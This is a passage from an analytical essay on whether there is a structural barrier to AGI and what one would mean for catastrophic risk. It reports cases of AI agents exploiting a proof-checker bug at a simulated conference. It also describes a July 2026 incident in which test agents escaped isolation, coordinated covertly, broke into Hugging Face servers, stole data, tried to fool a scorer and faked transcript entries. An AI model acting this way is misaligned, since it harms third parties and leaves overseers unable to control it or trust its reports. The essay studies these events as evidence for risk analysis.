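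Some of these answers, including data from a system's own attempts, are already in use. Others assume the ability in dispute. For example, economists estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks. That is a good answer if artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, but a sceptic denies they ever will be.

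Testing is a particular weakness, because a repair helps only if developers can tell that it worked. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to test general intelligence beyond the human level quickly and safely.

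Their argument relies heavily on groups of AI systems working together. They estimate that better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. So even if no single system got any better, a developer could run many more copies each year, and the copies could divide up a problem as the staff of a research institute do.

How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 101 copies has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. Genewein and colleagues say that present groups gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation,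 and they call it an open question whether a group of similar models can do what a varied group of people can.

A group can have abilities that its members lack. No single neuron can play chess, and one person couldn't build an airliner. But Genewein and colleagues use groups to explain how systems that already match people might surpass them. It isn't clear that a thousand systems could tell what matters in running a hotel if no single one of them can.

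### Whether the intelligence has to be genuine

The last part of the case is a reply to many of the philosophical objections at once. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that present language models already have general intelligence. They define this as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and they judge what is sufficient by the people we already call intelligent. No person is good at everything, so they argue that a machine doesn't have to be either, and that it doesn't have to think as people do.

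In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a reply published on the website Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) argues that engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought, so it is circular to treat those signs as evidence of thought. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but this doesn't show that it does, or that it values truth, which legal practice requires.

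The charge of circularity is fair for tests of whether a machine seems human. If developers reward a model for sounding thoughtful, a thoughtful tone is poor evidence of thought. The charge fails for tasks with an independent check, as Salvaggio concedes for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't. Roitblat similarly objects that passing a test doesn't show how a system passed it, since it might have used a trick that works only on that test. Testers can address this by giving the system new and different tasks. If it keeps succeeding, its method begins to look like a general ability.

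Chen and colleagues' standard is also lower than the usual performance standard for AGI. A system could be broad and deep enough to count as intelligent by their standard and still be worse than people at a fifth of all office work. Even if they are right, a sceptic can still argue that machines will never do that fifth.

### The record up to late 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

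METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In the paper's figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, while other estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. In May METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time depends on a handful of very long tasks, or is longer than any of them. Making more tasks of that length is slow, because skilled people have to spend days on each one.

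A model with a horizon of 16 hours will fail about half of the tasks that take a person two working days, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can replace someone for that long.

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of 50 problems. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

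The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise in the score. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best system of 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest. A more serious concern is that OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though it agreed not to train on them.

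Mathematical answers are easy to check, as are most software tasks and the games of ARC-AGI-3. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already developed precise concepts and rules. They may underestimate how far reinforcement learning can spread to other fields, but the evidence from AI agents doing research fits their view fairly well. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but OpenAI's figures also fit this view. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully still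 needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### What a trend can refute

Suppose a sceptic thinks AI will never run a hotel well, and a defender of scaling thinks it will by 2030. Both may expect AI to get better mathematics scores next year, so those scores can't settle their disagreement. Hubert Dreyfus liked to quote his brother Stuart, who compared such progress to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming to be getting closer to the moon. Measurements of the monkey's height would improve steadily until it reached the top of the tree.

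We know how tall a tree is, though, and why climbing it won't get us to the moon. A sceptic who can't say where progress should stop, or why, has only pointed out that it might. The trend counts against anyone who named a stopping point that AI has since passed, such as unfamiliar games or mathematical problems with no published solution. If someone argues that machines can't deal with anything new, and machines then deal with several new things, the next prediction from the same argument also deserves less trust.

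Defenders of scaling can also avoid refutation. If the network isn't enough, they can add memory, and if memory isn't enough, they can add robots. If a completely different design succeeds, they can point out that it also uses a lot of computing power. Nothing could count against scaling in this sense, because it is just a prediction that researchers will eventually succeed somehow. That prediction is so broad that it is almost compatible with Jaeger's view that any AGI will come from a biological laboratory.

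More definite versions of the case for scaling can be proven wrong. One is that developers can reach AGI mainly by putting more computing power into general methods of learning, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This would look wrong if computing power grew a thousandfold and systems still needed people to frame their research questions, or if the next large gains came from human knowledge built in by hand. Belova and colleagues propose a similar approach to the latter, in which researchers write out the concepts of each field, train small specialist models on them, and have another model pass each part of a question to the right specialist. If such systems clearly beat general models trained with far more computing power, that would be important evidence against the Bitter Lesson.

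The pioneers of scaling disagree about how much is missing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he described "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the changing public mood. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. His company's income depends on continued progress, although the second essay argues for slowing it down.

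Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and led much of its early work on large models, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was over. "It's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said. He doubted that a hundred times more computing power would transform today's systems, because they generalise much worse than people do. Many sceptics say something similar, but he thinks researchers can solve the problem. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years.

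## What a barrier would mean for catastrophic risk

If Sutskever is right, machines that learn as well as people do may exist within 20 years. Some researchers fear that such machines would permanently take control from humanity or wipe it out. A structural barrier to AGI would seem to remove this danger, and several barrier theorists argue that it does.

### From impossibility to safety

Landgrebe and Smith gave their book the subtitle *AI without fear*, and they regard it as hyperbole to say that hyperintelligent machines will "switch off" mankind. Their reasoning is short:

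1. A machine could take lasting control from people only if it had general intelligence.
2. No machine can have general intelligence.
3. So no machine will take lasting control.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is about what a takeover requires, and their argument from non-ergodic processes supports only the second.

Jaeger reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks an AGI "running free outside its preconfigured computational environment" is extremely unlikely, because algorithms have no goals of their own and depend on people for any effect they have on the world. He still worries about narrow tools that deceive people, repeats Dennett's warning that "counterfeit people" are at least as serious as counterfeit money, and calls regulation urgent. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge some lesser harms. They write that AI-generated code too often causes outages,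 and cite those at Amazon in March 2026 as an example.

Heylighen responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything into paperclips, including people. The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain power and remove obstacles. Heylighen argues that language models pick up human values along with human knowledge, so they would never propose making paperclips out of human flesh. He adds that no system could remove every possible obstacle, because there are endlessly many, from hurricanes to nesting birds.

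The point about obstacles does not rule out catastrophic risk, because a system would have to deal only with the obstacles it met, not with everything that might go wrong. A burglar, for example, has to deal only with the lock and the dog. Heylighen also grants that a system under strong pressure to maximise one measure tends to exploit loopholes in it, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can apply that kind of pressure.

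### Harm without understanding

Critics of the inference reply that harm depends on what a system can do, not on whether it understands what it is doing. In 2017 WannaCry, a computer worm with no intelligence, spread to more than 200,000 machines and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

A barrier protects people from a particular harm only if it keeps every system from becoming able to cause that harm. If machines can never found a new science, they cannot match the greatest scientists, but shutting down a hospital's computers does not require a new science.

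The barrier also offers no protection if there is a way around it. Tools or people can supply an ability that a system lacks. A search engine can provide facts that a model never learned, and a person can do lab work with advice from a system that can't do it itself. People can also give terrible goals to a system that has none of its own. Many systems together may also manage something that none of them could do alone.

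Even if progress at the frontier stopped, the danger wouldn't stay at its present level, because today's AI abilities would get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost any criminal could then afford a project that only a large company can afford today. Defenders would benefit from the lower prices too, and Genewein and colleagues note that in contests such as cyber-defence both sides might still need the most advanced systems.

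### What three catastrophes would require

How much protection a barrier gives depends on which of the five abilities it blocks and on the kind of catastrophe. A rough comparison looks like this:

| Ability | Major cyberattack | Biological weapon | Lasting loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring to things | Mainly accounts, files and machines | Physical materials, which people could handle | People, places and supplies as well as computers |
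| Modelling them | Software, which often gives immediate feedback | Living things, which are slow to test | How people and institutions will react |
| Telling what matters | Within a goal that someone has set | Within a goal that someone has set | Across every area of life, with no one defining the problems |
| Coping with change | For hours or weeks, as defenders respond | Partly, since people can revise the plan | For as long as people resist |
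| Forming and testing concepts | Rarely | Not necessarily, if the disease is already known | Probably, if people invent new defences |

A cyberattack requires the least contact with the physical world. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, which is a serious obstacle to software acting alone. It is less of an obstacle to a malicious group that already has a laboratory and wants expert advice, so a barrier that kept AI from gaining physical skills would protect people better from a rogue system than from such a group.

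Taking lasting control by force would require nearly everything in the table. People would respond by changing their laws, disconnecting machines and trying things that no record contains. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is most reassuring about this risk, because if they are right that machines can't cope with such changes, an attempted takeover would probably fail.

But people could also give control away. A government might hand tax collection, policing and defence over to AI systems one department at a time, until nobody was left who could do the work. It could then lose control even if no system had planned to take it. The systems would only need to be good enough for people to keep relying on them.

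### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no known solution.

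The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but some found a way to get online and to leave each other messages in a service they used for installing software. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of its servers and copied private data before the company shut them out on 13 July.

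METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their flags. Early reports had suggested that the agents were after the answers, and in July Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not even have considered this cheating.

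OpenAI agrees that the imagined check kept many agents going, but still calls looking up solutions online a main cause of the incident. Both motives could have played a part, since different agents may have had different goals, and neither involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. METR had over a thousand transcripts to support its account, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July, and had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading.

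The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. (Words like "recognise" and "believe" describe what the agents wrote as they reasoned and how they then acted. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they understood any of it.) METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. OpenAI describes one that had qualms about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

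This counts against Jaeger's claim that algorithms rely on people to affect the world. People had built the networks and left some working passwords exposed on the internet, but no person acted as an intermediary between the agents and Hugging Face's servers. Jaeger could fairly say that the agents' goals still came from a test that people had set, but that didn't protect Hugging Face.

The incident also counts against Heylighen's expectation that unethical steps are too improbable for a language model to take. The agents that refused fit his account, but most agents on the board didn't refuse. His explanation covers learning from human text, and these models had also been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that during one such training run, models searched for hidden files and probed the limits of tools more often, and the training then reinforced this behavior. Some agents also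 showed instrumental convergence on a small scale, despite having no single overriding goal. They began to gather passwords and access for the group's benefit when their own tasks didn't need them.

As a group, the agents got around limits that each had alone. An agent stops running once it submits an answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents arranged for the others to receive information about the scoring after they themselves had stopped, even though this risked failing their own tasks. Another agent passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget. METR thinks even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have achieved as much alone.

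### What the agents got right and wrong

The incident is good evidence that present systems can deal with an unfamiliar part of the real world, as long as that part is software. The systems found passwords that opened real accounts. They predicted how other people's programs would behave, tested the predictions and discovered flaws that nobody had reported. When one route failed, they looked for another, and they kept this up for days.

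They even formed their own concept, calling an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, since they thought the scorer would detect this. They warned newcomers not to look at their flags, and pressed poisoned agents to take part in risky experiments because those agents supposedly had nothing left to lose. But no scorer was checking, so the distinction didn't affect any agent's result. An agent that submitted its flag would have passed, then stopped running before it could tell the others, so the concept was harder to test than to form. A person who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake, so this isn't clearly a weakness of machines.

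The incident is weaker evidence about a takeover for other reasons too. The agents were pursuing a test score, and their attack on Hugging Face lasted days, not years. Around the time Hugging Face shut them out, one agent that had lost access to a service guessed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controlling program. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both findings itself, after the incident.

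METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. This finding does bear on lasting control, because people would rely on such transcripts to find out what an agent had done. However, all the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, and the agents wrote only about fooling the scorer.

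### When poor contact makes a system more dangerous

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. If they had known, they would probably have cheated on the test and left Hugging Face alone. So a capable system may do more damage when it understands reality poorly, and a barrier that kept systems from judging unfamiliar situations well would leave this danger in place.

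One precedent involved no AI. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. The system lacked his ability to tell what mattered, which would have made it more dangerous if the Soviet Union had connected it directly to its own missiles.

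Better performance can increase the danger if people stop checking. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake in 20 of every 1,000 unfamiliar situations, and people reviewing its work catch nine in ten of those mistakes, so two get through. A better system makes only five, but it is so reliable in familiar situations that people stop reviewing its work, and all five get through.

A barrier that limited an AGI's contact with reality would make it harder for the AGI to carry out a long plan against opponents who keep changing their own plans. Accidents would therefore probably be a larger share of the risk, and deliberate takeovers a smaller one. People can recover from most accidents, but not from one that starts a nuclear war.

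### Time gained from slow experiments

Some fears about AGI depend on speed. If AI systems improve AI systems, their abilities might grow too fast for anyone to respond. The embodied bottleneck, the limit that physical experiments place on research, could slow this down. If each new generation of AI took three months to build, ten generations would take at least two and a half years, even if designing them took no time.

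This would only delay the tenth generation, so it would not be a barrier. Some of the growth also requires no building work. Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms alone have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and researchers can test many new algorithms on computers they already have. The group expects this kind of growth to level off eventually, as it usually does in nature, but doesn't know when.

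A delay of two and a half years could still matter a great deal if governments and companies used it to improve safeguards. It would help much less against a cyberattack, which requires little or no physical experimentation.

### An illustrative calculation

Someone who finds the arguments for a barrier plausible but not certain can ask how far they should lower her estimate of the risk. The numbers here are invented to show the method and aren't forecasts. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe caused by systems well short of AGI, whether or not a barrier exists. If nothing stops developers from building systems that could take lasting control, these add another 10 percentage points. Let b be her credence that there is a structural barrier to AGI, meaning how probable she thinks it is. Let c be the chance that such a barrier, if it exists, also stops every system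 and group of systems from being able to take control. Her total risk, in per cent, is

2 + 10 × (1 − bc)

| Credence in a barrier to AGI (b) | Total risk if any such barrier prevents a takeover (c = 1) | Total risk if there is only a one-in-four chance that it does (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 7% | 10.75% |
| 90% | 3% | 9.75% |
| 100% | 2% | 9.5% |

With c = 1, even someone who only half believes the barrier arguments would lower the total from 12 per cent to 7. With c = 0.25, someone certain that AGI is impossible would lower it only to 9.5 per cent. The second column assumes the first premise of Landgrebe and Smith's inference, that a takeover requires general intelligence, so most of the reassurance depends on a premise they hardly argue for.

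The total stays at or above 2 per cent, however high the credence in a barrier. At 90 per cent credence in the second column, two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from systems short of AGI, which supports Jaeger's view that existing tools deserve the attention. The risk from these systems could also grow if people relaxed because they believed in a barrier. If weaker safeguards doubled it to 4 per cent, the total in the same row would rise from 3 to 5 per cent.
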